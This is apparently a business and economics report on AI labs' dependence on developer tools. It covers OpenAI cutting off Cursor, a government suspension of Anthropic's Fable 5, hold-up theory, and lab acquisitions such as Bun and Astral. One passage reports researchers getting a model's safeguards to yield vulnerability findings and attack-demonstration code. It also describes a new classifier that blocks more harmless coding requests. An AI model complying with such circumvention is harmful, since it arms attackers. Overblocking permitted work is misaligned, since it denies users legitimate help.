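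OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, citing two earlier cases involving Musk's companies. It said Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and in 2026 Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The second case concerned distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, explains why a coding tool increases this risk. Cursor could produce a concentrated stream of OpenAI's answers on writing, debugging and reviewing code, which would be useful for training Grok. IDC also notes that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing the models.

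IDC also saw a competitive purpose. Once Cursor was no longer a leading way to use OpenAI's models, developers who wanted those models would have more reason to choose Codex. On this reading, OpenAI was giving up revenue from Cursor to gain more control over how programmers accessed its best models.

Winning users for Codex was probably not a sufficient motive. Cursor also offered Claude and Grok, and developers could keep using OpenAI's existing models there with their own keys at standard prices. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) judged that OpenAI had little leverage because Cursor's new owner already had a frontier lab. If only 10% of the affected usage had moved to Codex, then at the margins used above OpenAI would have recovered 80 cents for every $2 it gave up. The remaining $1.20 would have had to come from other benefits, such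 as keeping its outputs away from Grok's developers or slowing Cursor's growth. OpenAI's real margins are private, so this is a rough estimate.

Distrust explains OpenAI's conduct fairly well. OpenAI at once withheld new models, whose outputs would have been the most valuable for training a competitor. It still let users connect with their own keys, which would give it a direct contract with each user and, in IDC's view, could make misuse easier to trace. It eventually agreed to supply Astra after obtaining stronger protections for its outputs. A company mainly interested in moving programmers to Codex would have had less reason to put its best model back into a competing tool.

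Some details fit less well with the idea that OpenAI feared SpaceX was about to copy its current models. OpenAI chose the longest notice available, which gave SpaceX another 76 days of answers from those models. Requiring developers to use their own keys would not have kept the answers out of SpaceX's software, since developers would still have read them in SpaceX's editor. OpenAI was more likely concerned about Astra and what came after it.

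OpenAI also had a contractual reason to act early, because its right to cancel lasted only for a limited time after the change of ownership. A company unsure whether to trust SpaceX had to give notice within that period or lose the right. Giving notice preserved OpenAI's ability to leave and improved its position in any talks about new terms. The feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, may have made a quiet settlement harder. A federal jury had rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI only a few months before. But hostility alone cannot explain the agreement the two companies reached in December.

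Anthropic had the same reason to worry about Grok but took the opposite course. The State of AI (2026) recounts that in January 2026 Anthropic cut xAI's engineers off from Claude after finding that they were reaching it through Cursor. It had earlier revoked OpenAI's access to its API. Yet when SpaceX came to own both xAI and Cursor, Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity.

Anthropic buys computing capacity from SpaceX, and IDC considers this a plausible reason for the different treatment. Cutting off Cursor might have put that supply at risk, so *b* was probably negative for Anthropic. Anthropic also stood to gain business, because some of the usage that OpenAI was giving up would move to Claude. A toolmaker's risk of being cut off can therefore depend on what else its owner sells to the lab, as well as on whether the two compete. Windsurf had nothing comparable to offer in June 2025, and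 as far as outsiders could tell, its expected buyer didn't either.

The December agreement shows that both companies preferred continuing supply on the new terms to ending it, but the August notice was not necessarily a bluff. OpenAI may have been ready to withdraw its models until SpaceX accepted the protections, or until the two teams made what OpenAI called "important technical progress" that allowed the models to stay. Because the price is undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI gained mainly safeguards, money or wider distribution for Astra.

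The case also doesn't show how many users would leave a tool after a cut-off. Cursor's users never lost the existing OpenAI models, and those who left during the three months of uncertainty may have had other reasons, including the new owner. The case is better evidence about bargaining, because a lab with about 5% of a toolmaker's traffic was able to reopen its contract, and the toolmaker's new owner agreed to new restrictions on how it could use the lab's outputs.

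### The June 2026 interruption of Claude models

Customers can also lose a model that its supplier wants to keep selling. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models remained available.

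A US official said that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to the Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later confirmed that the department had relaxed the controls, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

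The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic said several less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's customers had no part in this dispute and could not resolve it.

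GitHub Copilot added Fable 5 on the day of its release and lost it on June 12. GitHub (2026) told customers that the suspension covered every version of Copilot and that older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, still worked. Buying through a reseller gave no protection. Amazon's cloud division said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. In 2025, by contrast, Windsurf could still get at least some Claude capacity elsewhere because Anthropic had reduced only its direct supply.

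The models came back in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day, having been unavailable for 19 days. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

The restored Fable 5 was also slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Blocked requests now went to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A toolmaker that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had reason to retest it in July.

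The damage was probably limited, because few companies can build a product around a model in three days, and those that had just switched could go back to an older one. The same order six months after launch could have been far more disruptive.

The calculation at the start of this section does not predict such an event. Anthropic gained no users by suspending its best model, and it opposed the order requiring the suspension. Checking whether a supplier competes with its customer would not have revealed the risk either. A longer notice period in the contract would not have helped, because Anthropic could not lawfully have kept serving the customers the order covered.

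A second supplier offers some protection against government restrictions, but less than it would against a dispute with one lab. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A toolmaker with contracts at both labs could have had its access to both labs' newest models restricted in the same month, and would then have had to use their older ones.

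## Why a company buys a supplier instead of signing a contract

A company that fears losing a supplier can negotiate a better contract or buy the supplier. Buying seems surer but costs far more. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked the broader question of why companies do any work themselves if markets coordinate production so well. He observed that a worker who moves between departments of one company usually does so because a manager says so, without any change in prices. In the United States, transactions inside companies are worth roughly as much as those in markets, according to *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007).

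Coase argued that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. One long contract avoids repeated negotiation, but the further ahead it runs, the less the buyer knows about what it will want. The contract therefore describes the service in general terms and leaves the details for later. An employment contract leaves the most open, since the employee agrees to follow, within limits, instructions the employer has not yet thought of. An AI company that cannot predict what its agent will need from a runtime in two years has a similar reason to prefer giving instructions over negotiating.

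The same reasoning explains why one giant company doesn't do everything. Managers make more mistakes as they take on more work, especially when the new work differs from the old, so a lab that is good at training models may run a package manager badly. In Coase's account, a company grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from outside.

### How an investment exposes the buyer

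Some contracts are risky as well as costly, because one side can demand better terms after the other has invested. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) imagine a printer who installs a press to serve a publisher for $5,500 a day, of which $4,000 covers the press and $1,500 covers running it. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500, taking almost $2,000 a day from the printer, who would do no better by refusing.

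Economists call this hold-up: one side demands better terms after the other has sunk money into the relationship. It doesn't require an initial monopoly, because the printer may have had dozens of possible customers before installing the press. Klein and colleagues used the idea to explain why newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not. Unlike a book publisher, a newspaper cannot wait a week for another printer.

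A buyer can be as exposed as a seller. Suppose an AI company spends $14 million fitting its coding agent to one toolmaker's runtime. The agent then earns $16 million, net of the agreed price for the runtime, or $9 million if the company has to switch to the best alternative. At the agreed price, the investment is worth making because the company gains $2 million. But once the $14 million is spent, the toolmaker can demand up to $7 million more before the company would do better to leave. If the company expects the toolmaker to take half of that, it will not invest, because it would net $12.5 million and lose $1.5 million overall.

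Let *I* be the investment, *V* what the buyer nets with its supplier, *A* what it nets with the best alternative, and *s* the share of the difference that the supplier captures. The buyer invests only if

*V* − *s*(*V* − *A*) ≥ *I*

With the figures above, *s* can be no more than two sevenths, or about 29%.

The toolmaker also loses when the company refuses to invest, so it has a reason to reassure the company. It could pay the company $2 million at the start. Even after the later demand, the company would then be $0.5 million ahead and the toolmaker $1.5 million ahead. Like other introductory discounts, this is hard to offer when the product is already free.

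The company can also protect itself by making its investment less specific to the toolmaker. If it spends another $0.5 million on a software layer that works with several runtimes, and this raises the value of its alternative from $9 million to $14 million, the toolmaker can capture only $1 million. The company ends up $0.5 million ahead, but it spent the money on the layer purely to improve its bargaining position. Klein and colleagues count this kind of waste among the costs of hold-up.

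A contract that fixes the price would stop the toolmaker from demanding more money, but the toolmaker could still delay repairs, neglect features the customer needs, or argue that a new request falls outside the agreement. Even a clear contract gives limited protection if the customer's product would suffer for months while a court decided the case. Companies therefore rely heavily on reputation, since a supplier that cheats one customer may lose others. Reputation works poorly when the supplier has little future business to protect, as when a start-up is running out of money.

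The approach became known as transaction-cost economics. Its leading advocate, Oliver Williamson, says in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that working at the US Justice Department showed him that antitrust officials needed organisation theory as well as economics. Williamson associated hold-up with "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, considers this misleading, because hold-up can happen without deceit if the contract fails to cover an event and the supplier would gain more than its reputation is worth. OpenAI's notice to Cursor does not quite fit this definition, since their contract did cover a change of owner.

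Transaction-cost theory predicts that companies will buy suppliers when one side could capture a lot of value from the other. Contracts become more expensive to write and enforce as the value at risk grows, while the cost of managing the work internally should stay about the same. After a purchase, managers can settle a dispute by giving an order, and courts will rarely intervene.

### What ownership changes, and for whom

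A purchase transfers machines, code and trademarks, but employees can still resign. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, built their property-rights theory around this limit. Contracts leave gaps, and the owner of an asset decides how it is used in situations the contract doesn't cover. Ownership therefore strengthens a party's bargaining position and, as Social Science Space explains, its incentive to invest. Only one side can have full control, so protecting the buyer's incentive weakens the seller's.

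Suppose the AI company in the example buys the runtime. If the founders then make demands, the company can hire other engineers to maintain the code and still net $14 million. That leaves only $2 million to bargain over, and if the founders get half, the company nets $15 million. It therefore goes ahead with its $14 million investment, and the two sides together gain $2 million they would otherwise have lost.

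But the founders may also have an investment to make. Suppose redesigning part of the runtime would cost them $5 million and be worth $8 million to the AI company, whether or not the AI company makes its own investment. While the founders are independent, they could sell the redesign to other customers for $6 million. They can therefore expect $6 million plus half of the remaining $2 million, or $7 million, so they do the work. Once they have sold their company, they can no longer take the redesign elsewhere. As employees, they can expect half of the $8 million, or $4 million, which doesn't cover their cost.

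The purchase in this case allows an investment that would gain $2 million but prevents one that would gain $3 million, so the two sides together end up $1 million worse off. In general, the party whose investment matters most should own the asset. A lab may safely own a mature runtime that mainly needs maintenance, while a young one that depends on its founders' ideas may do better independently. Bonuses and shares can restore some of the founders' motivation, but only if the buyer can tell which work deserves a reward.

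A purchase is even less useful when only the supplier's founders can maintain the tool. The AI company would own the code, but if the founders left, it would still have to use the $9 million alternative. The founders could therefore still capture $3.5 million, and the company still would not invest. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) concludes more generally that an indispensable person should own the asset, because owning it gives nobody else any power.

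An open-source licence allows customers to copy and modify the code, so they have a better fallback if the supplier demands worse terms, even without buying the supplier. Fear of such hold-up should therefore be a weaker reason to buy an open-source toolmaker than a proprietary one.

### When two companies each add a margin

Buying a supplier can also lower prices by removing what economists call a double margin. When a supplier and its customer both have some power over price, each adds a margin without counting the sales the other loses as a result.

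Suppose a toolmaker sells a coding subscription that runs on a lab's model. At a monthly price of $*p*, it sells 100 − *p* thousand subscriptions. Serving each one costs the lab $20, and the toolmaker has no other costs. The prices that maximise profit are as follows:

| | Two companies | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's charge to the toolmaker | $60 | none |
| Price to subscribers | $80 | $60 |
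| Subscriptions | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Lab's monthly profit | $800,000 | |
| Toolmaker's monthly profit | $400,000 | |
| Combined monthly profit | $1,200,000 | $1,600,000 |

A merger would raise the combined profit by a third and cut the price by a quarter, but Klein and colleagues point out that a sufficiently detailed contract can do the same. The lab could charge its cost of $20 per subscription plus a fixed fee of $1 million a month. The toolmaker would then choose a price of $60 and keep $600,000, and each company would earn $200,000 more than before. The case for a merger therefore depends on why the companies can't agree on such a contract.

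Removing double margins is a weak reason to buy the maker of a free tool, such as a runtime, because the maker charges no margin and supplying another copy costs it almost nothing. It is a better reason for a lab to buy a company that resells its model, as SpaceX did with Cursor, although competition between labs limits the margin each can charge.

### Other motives and what they predict

A company may buy a supplier to steer what it builds next. An independent toolmaker divides its time among thousands of users, and a contract can't easily list improvements that nobody has thought of, but an owner can reassign the engineers. If this was the motive, the buyer's requests should start to take priority over other users'.

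Another buyer may mainly want the team. The deal is then likely to include large payments to employees who stay, and the original product may decline while they work on something else. A buyer can sometimes hire people from a supplier without buying the whole company, as Google did with Windsurf.

Third, the buyer may want to keep a complement cheap. A coding agent is worth more when the tools it uses are free, reliable and popular. Suppose a lab earns $500 million a year from its agent and would lose 5% of that if a free runtime it uses were neglected. Spending $10 million a year on the runtime's engineers would save the lab $25 million a year, even if the runtime earned nothing. The lab should then keep the runtime free for everybody, including its rivals' customers, because widespread use makes it better. But a donation could achieve much of this, so a purchase suggests that the lab wanted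 something more, such as certainty that a rival would not buy the toolmaker.

A buyer that wanted to deny a free tool to its rivals would lose no sales by cutting them off. The main deterrent would be the risk that users would object and that someone would fork the code.

| Motive | Expected result of the purchase | Strength when the tool is free and open source |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent hold-up | Buyer commits more of its product to the tool | Weak, because the buyer can copy the code |
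| Remove a double margin | Lower prices and higher sales | None |
| Steer the roadmap | Buyer's requests come first | Strong |
| Hire the team | Retention payments; product may decline | Strong |
| Keep a complement cheap | Tool stays free for everyone | Strong, though a donation might do |
| Deny rivals | Rivals get worse access or move away | Limited, because rivals can fork the code |

These predictions help interpret deals such as the purchases of Bun and Astral, but testing them takes time. In the first year, a lab that wants to keep a complement cheap may behave the same way as one that plans to deny it to rivals later. One purchase can also serve several motives, as in the case economists have argued over most.

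### General Motors and Fisher Body

In 1919, General Motors (GM) agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies, the kind with a roof and windows, from Fisher Body for ten years. It would pay Fisher's costs plus 17.6%. GM also bought 60% of Fisher's shares, although for five years a trust prevented it from using them to overrule the Fisher brothers. GM bought the remaining shares in 1926.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian presented this as a case of hold-up. The exclusive contract protected Fisher, which had to build plants for GM's models, but it prevented GM from buying elsewhere. They wrote that when demand for closed cars rose sharply, GM found the price too high and Fisher refused to build plants next to GM's own. By 1924 GM considered the arrangement intolerable and began negotiating a full purchase. In *The holdup game*, Brooks (2016) calls their account the classic citation on the subject.

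Five independently written papers challenged the Fisher Body story in 2000, according to Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006). One of them, Coase's *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), lists eight new body plants that Fisher built from 1922 to 1925, all near GM factories. Coase also thought it absurd that GM would have promoted the Fisher brothers to its board and top committees while they were exploiting it.

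Klein conceded the point about location but argued that the hold-up was over who paid for the plants. According to *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors* (Klein, 2007), Fisher used its reluctance to build the plants to make GM pay for half of them, contrary to the original understanding, while the pricing formula stayed the same. The 17.6% margin was supposed to give Fisher a return on its own capital. Suppose a plant costs $8.8 million and makes bodies at a cost of $10 million a year, so Fisher's annual margin is $1.76 million. If Fisher pays for the whole plant, its return is 20%. If GM pays for half, the same margin gives Fisher a 40% return on what it invested.

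Coase considered the same payments ordinary business. When he toured American factories in 1931 and 1932, managers told him that customers often paid for equipment that only they would use, in order to avoid such disputes. A. O. Smith, which made car frames in Milwaukee with machinery built largely for GM, supplied GM harmoniously for decades without a merger. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether GM's payments were the hold-up or a safeguard against it.

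Two facts about the shares count against the revised story. GM owned 60% of Fisher, so about 60 cents of every extra dollar of Fisher's profit already belonged to GM, although GM couldn't freely use the money. Klein says the 1926 terms didn't reward Fisher for its earlier hold-up, but GM paid $136 million in stock for shares that the market valued at $92.3 million. A buyer may pay a premium for many reasons, but this premium hardly suggests that GM bargained hard.

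Organizations and Markets' *GM-Fisher* (2008) quotes the legal scholar Victor Goldberg's argument that no court would have enforced the contract, because Fisher had not really committed to anything. Klein replied that both companies behaved as though the contract bound them, which is what matters for explaining their decisions.

The other motives better explain why GM invested in Fisher Body. In *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, Freeland (2000) uses letters and court records to show that GM wanted the Fisher brothers themselves, who knew more than anyone about closed car bodies. GM first tried to hire four of the six brothers. When they refused to split up, it bought into their company and gave four of them 5% of its profits for five years. In 1924, as those terms expired, GM replaced them with a share plan that ran to 1929.

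GM also wanted to control Fisher's plans. By the mid-1920s styling sold cars, and GM changed its models every year, so its engineers needed to design the body and the chassis together. GM wanted a new body plant in Flint, while Fisher, which had other customers in Detroit, preferred to expand there. The purchase settled this dispute, so Freeland accepts that investment in specific plants played some part in the decision.

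Finally, GM wanted Fisher's whole capacity at a time when Fisher was expanding to serve Chrysler. Ford, Chrysler, Hudson and Studebaker stopped buying from Fisher soon after GM bought it. Hudson had to acquire its own body plants, and its profits fell from $21.4 million in 1925 to $5.4 million in 1926, although its output did not change. A software tool would not give its owner the same advantage, since rivals can download it at the same time, but its maintainers' time is limited, just as factory space is.

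The clearest hold-up came after the merger. The brothers lost their fortune in the Depression, and in 1934 they threatened to leave GM together unless they got options on its shares. They asked for 200,000 at $40 each and settled for 100,000, which executives of GM and its main shareholder, Du Pont, supplied from their own holdings. One of those involved called it "almost a 'hold up'". Eight years after the merger, GM's managers still knew too little about making car bodies to let the brothers go. In property-rights theory, this is the risk of depending on indispensable people. Any lab that buys a toolmaker for its founders and then leaves all the knowledge with them takes the same risk.

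### Evidence from many companies

Broad studies support transaction-cost theory better than its most famous example does. Lafontaine and Slade reviewed research on the causes and effects of integration. Most studies found that companies were more likely to do work internally when it required relationship-specific investments, as the theory predicts. Property-rights theory is harder to test because its predictions depend on whose investment matters more, which outsiders can rarely measure. Lafontaine and Slade also concluded that integration usually benefited consumers as well as the companies.

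Most of these studies link the decision to integrate with rough signs of contracting trouble, such as how specialised a part is, and few have data on actual disputes. Companies also choose which suppliers to buy, so good results from those deals don't mean that other deals would have turned out equally well.

In a later study, *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (2020), Fernando Luco and Guillermo Marshall examined soft-drink makers that bought their bottlers, some of which also bottled a competitor's drinks. Prices fell for drinks that no longer carried separate markups from the maker and the bottler, but rose for the competitor's drinks from the same bottlers. The merged company earned more on its own brands, so it had a reason to steer customers towards them. A company that owns both a code editor and an AI model has a similar incentive if the editor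 also sells other labs' models.

Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson suggest that companies own suppliers mainly to share intangible inputs, such as management skill, rather than to secure supplies. *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (2014), their study of American companies that owned plants at successive stages of production, found that about half of the supplying plants shipped nothing to their own company's plants further down the chain. It also found that plants came to resemble their new owner's other plants after a purchase. Sharing intangible inputs explains a lab's purchase of the maker of a free tool better than hold-up does, since the lab could already use the code and has mostly gained the people who understand it.

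## Developer-tool companies bought by AI companies

On December 2, 2025, Anthropic bought the start-up behind Bun, the JavaScript runtime that Claude Code runs on. OpenAI announced two purchases in 2026, Astral in March and Pierre Computer Company in November. All three start-ups gave away the tools they were best known for, so Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept using those tools without buying the companies.

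### Anthropic and Bun

Bun can pack a JavaScript program and its runtime into a single file that runs on machines without Bun or Node.js. Anthropic distributes Claude Code to millions of users in this form. "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks," Bun's developers wrote when announcing its sale to Anthropic.

Anthropic still had some protection in case Bun's developers stopped work. The copies on users' machines would have kept running, and Anthropic could have continued to ship the last good version. It could also have returned to Node.js, since Claude Code had run on it before and Bun aims to run the same programs. Switching back would have meant losing some speed and a convenient way to distribute the agent.

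Bun relied on Anthropic too. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote that over several months a Claude Code bot had more changes accepted into Bun's code than any other account. The bot mostly fixed bugs. It submitted fixes with tests that failed in the released version and passed in the new one, then responded to reviewers' comments.

Bun had raised $26 million from investors but had no revenue. The usual answer to questions about how it would make money was that it would eventually sell cloud hosting. But it had enough money left for more than four years, and its monthly downloads grew 25% in October 2025, to over 7.2 million. Sumner wrote that the company didn't have to join Anthropic.

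Bun was therefore not about to close when Anthropic bought it. The likelier danger was that its engineers would eventually move from the runtime to a hosting product that could repay the investors, and Sumner described the sale as a way to skip that stage. In *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, Willison (2026) read the Bun deal as mainly a way to keep a crucial dependency maintained. That reading is plausible if Anthropic was worried about Bun's maintenance over the next five years rather than the next year.

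Hold-up does not explain Anthropic's purchase of Bun well, because Bun charged nothing and its team had already been prioritizing Claude Code's issues for several months. Anthropic said this collaboration led to Claude Code's new installer. It is also harder to argue that Anthropic bought Bun to steer its plans, since Anthropic was already getting much of what an owner would ask for. But Sumner gave Anthropic that priority voluntarily and could later have given it to another lab.

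Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, first discussed joining Anthropic on a four-hour walk with Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. After about three more conversations with Cherny, he had similar ones with many of Anthropic's competitors. He didn't say whether any of them made an offer. If OpenAI had bought Bun, the engineers responsible for Claude Code's runtime would have worked for the maker of Codex, a competing product.

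Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by November 2025. If a hostile or careless owner of Bun had reduced that revenue by 3%, Anthropic would have lost $30 million a year, more than investors had put into Bun. Even a one-in-five chance of losing that much every year for five years would have been worth about $30 million to avoid, before discounting. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes first acquisition with purchase of Bun to accelerate Claude Code* (2025) gives the price as undisclosed, so outsiders can't compare this estimate with what Anthropic paid.

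Anthropic also wanted Bun's team. Its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said Bun had the kind of technical excellence the company wanted to bring in, and Willison credits Bun's founder, Sumner, with a significant improvement in Claude Code's performance by the following March. If Sumner spends his time on Claude Code, he may have less for Bun's other users. Bun said it would hire more engineers, which could make up for this. Anthropic still faces the risk that Sumner will leave, much as General Motors did with the Fisher brothers.

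Anthropic and Bun promised that Bun would stay open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code. The promise matters most to Factory and OpenCode, whose coding agents compete with Claude Code and also run on Bun. Bun compared its new position to that of V8, the JavaScript engine Google develops for its Chrome browser, but said it would have more independence to serve other users. The comparison is fairly reassuring, because Node.js has long used V8 without belonging to Google.

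A company that buys a supplier also takes on that supplier's dependencies. Anthropic's runtime, Bun, executes JavaScript with JavaScriptCore, the engine Apple develops for Safari, so the runtime still depends on a component from another large technology company. Like Bun, JavaScriptCore is open source, and Apple has little reason to restrict its use.

### Astral's Python tools

Astral makes three popular tools for Python. The package manager uv installs the libraries a project needs and keeps them separate from those of other projects. Ruff looks for likely mistakes and formats code, and ty checks for type errors, such as passing text to a function that expects a number. Willison considers uv by far the most important of the three. It was downloaded more than 126 million times in the month before the deal, including repeated downloads by automated test systems.

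OpenAI depended on Astral less than Anthropic depended on Bun. OpenAI wrote the Codex command-line program in Rust, and the program doesn't need Astral's uv to run. But Astral's tools complement Codex, because an agent repairing a Python project has to install libraries, run the code and check the result, and the tools do all of this quickly. OpenAI (2026) said it would integrate them with Codex after the deal closed so that agents could work with them more directly. Willison doubted that building Ruff and ty into the agent would achieve much more than telling it when to run them.

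Hiring Astral's engineers may have mattered more. Astral also writes its tools in Rust, and Willison thought Andrew Gallant, the Astral engineer who wrote the search tool ripgrep, might be worth the whole price. Willison expected OpenAI to want both the product and the team, but warned that he had seen similar deals end up being only for the team.

OpenAI promised Astral's users less than Anthropic promised Bun's. Anthropic said Bun would remain open source and named the licence, while OpenAI said only that it "plans to support" Astral's open-source products. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, went further, telling users that the team would keep building in the open. Douglas Creager, another Astral employee, acknowledged on the forum Hacker News that nobody could guarantee that motives would not change years later.

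Neither company mentioned pyx, a paid registry where organisations can keep their own Python packages. Astral had announced it in August 2025 as its first real source of income. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested that pyx could bring OpenAI new revenue, but Willison was less convinced that it made sense inside OpenAI. His doubt seems reasonable, because a small registry business would contribute little next to Codex, which OpenAI said had over two million weekly users, three times as many as at the start of the year. Organisations that had planned to use pyx had more reason to worry than users of the free tools.

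It is unclear whether OpenAI has completed its purchase of Astral. The deal needed regulatory approval, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) reported on March 19 that it hadn't closed. On December 3, *AI Acquisitions* (2026), by the software-training company Ardan Labs, still described an agreement to acquire Astral, but said that Anthropic "has acquired" Bun.

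### Pierre's libraries and code storage

OpenAI (2026) announced on November 4 that it would buy Pierre, a small company whose software was already in the Codex app. Pierre's Trees and Diffs libraries are both open source. Trees draws the sidebar for browsing a project's folders, and Diffs shows which lines of a file have changed. *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the terms are undisclosed.

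Pierre also sells Code Storage, a service that lets apps and agents store code and its history using Git, the standard program for tracking changes to software. Pierre says the service helped Lovable, a start-up whose product builds apps from written descriptions, cut the delay in retrieving code by about 70%. Some observers saw the purchase as a challenge to Microsoft's GitHub. OpenAI had revealed its own code storage system, Pando, two days earlier, so it presumably wanted Pierre's engineers and their experience serving outside customers more than storage for its own code.

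Diffs and Code Storage carry different risks for Pierre's customers. A company that uses Diffs has a copy it can keep, but one that uses Code Storage depends on machines that Pierre runs, and OpenAI will decide how long to keep them running after the deal closes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) reports that customers can continue using the service after closing while OpenAI works to bring the service's features into Codex. The article gives no end date, so it is unclear whether the service will last or is only available during a transition.

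Lovable shows how these purchases can leave one customer dependent on more than one AI company. Anthropic named it as a user of Bun, and it stores code with Pierre. Once the Pierre deal closes, Lovable will use one lab's runtime and another lab's code storage service, and both labs sell agents that can also build apps. If relations worsened, Lovable could keep a copy of Bun, but leaving Pierre's Code Storage would mean moving its customers' projects and rebuilding the connection to its product.

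The Pierre deal also needed regulatory approval, and the companies said they would remain separate until it closed, so this report treats it as pending. OpenAI had already bought Ona in June 2026. Ona provides cloud environments where an agent can keep working after the programmer's session ends, and OpenAI said it would help Codex do work that isn't tied to one device. Together, the three companies would let OpenAI improve how Codex installs packages, runs for long periods, and stores and displays the code it writes.

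### Other purchases

AI companies have also bought companies that make tools for testing products, training models and managing computers. Statsig lets a company show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Neptune and Weights & Biases record how a model changes during training. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, bought Weights & Biases. Promptfoo looks for security flaws in AI applications. SchedMD develops Slurm, which decides which jobs run on which machines in a large computing cluster.

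| Deal | Prior use by the buyer | Stated reason | Use by the buyer's rivals | Promise to customers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Statsig, September 2025 | Yes, for product tests | Faster product development | Claude Code sent it performance data | Service continues, run independently | Statsig's founder became a senior OpenAI executive |
| OpenAI and Neptune, December 2025 | Yes, in training models | Better view of how models learn | Other model developers used it | Service for a transition period only | Hosted service closed in March 2026 |
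| OpenAI and Promptfoo, March 2026 | Yes | Security tests for business customers' agents | Anthropic used it | Open-source project continues | Project stayed open source |
| CoreWeave and Weights & Biases, March 2025 | Mainly shared customers | One platform for computing and development | Customers ran it on competing clouds | Free choice of cloud continues | Deal closed in May; joint products in June |
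| Nvidia and SchedMD, December 2025 | Worked together for over a decade | Support for open-source AI and scientific computing | Computers with AMD chips run Slurm | Slurm stays open source and vendor-neutral | Nvidia took over development and support |

OpenAI bought three of the companies in this section and had already used tools from each. *OpenAI Buys Neptune.ai* (Faisal, 2026) describes tools OpenAI and Neptune had built to let researchers compare thousands of training runs and spot problems as they arose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI would integrate the tools "deep into our training stack".

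Neptune's other customers fared worst after OpenAI bought the company. They had about three months to export their records and find another service, even though they had done nothing to provoke this and most didn't compete with OpenAI. Subscriptions from a few outside teams were probably worth less to OpenAI than the time of the engineers needed to serve them.

Nvidia has a much better reason to keep its promise that Slurm will remain open source and vendor-neutral. It earns its money from chips, and a cluster is more useful when its scheduling software is reliable and familiar. Its incentive is weaker for clusters of AMD chips, because improving Slurm there helps a competitor. Nvidia could keep Slurm open source and still add support for its own new chips first. Vendor neutrality is therefore harder to check than open-source status, since outsiders would have to compare how quickly Nvidia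 fixes different companies' problems.

### How rivals respond

The clearest case of customers leaving after a deal is Scale AI, which used large numbers of contractors to label and write training data for AI labs. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with the company. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year, nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly pulling back as well.

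OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, but said it had begun winding down the relationship before Meta's investment. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and its new chief executive attributed the cuts partly to expanding too quickly.

Google's main concern was that Meta could learn about its work through Scale, not that Scale would refuse to serve it. Orders for training data reveal what a lab is trying to teach its models, and customers sometimes showed Scale's contractors unreleased products. Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes and Scale promised to protect customers' information, but Google would have had to trust that promise on some of its most sensitive work. Google could also leave fairly easily, because labs commonly used several data suppliers and could send each new batch of work to a different one.

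Scale is therefore a good guide to what may happen only with developer tools that collect information about their customers' work. Services that record training runs, such as Weights & Biases, or that store code hold information a rival would like to see. A runtime or package manager on the customer's own machine need not send its maker anything. A lab can keep using Bun without telling Anthropic what it is building, although its bug reports may reveal some of that work.

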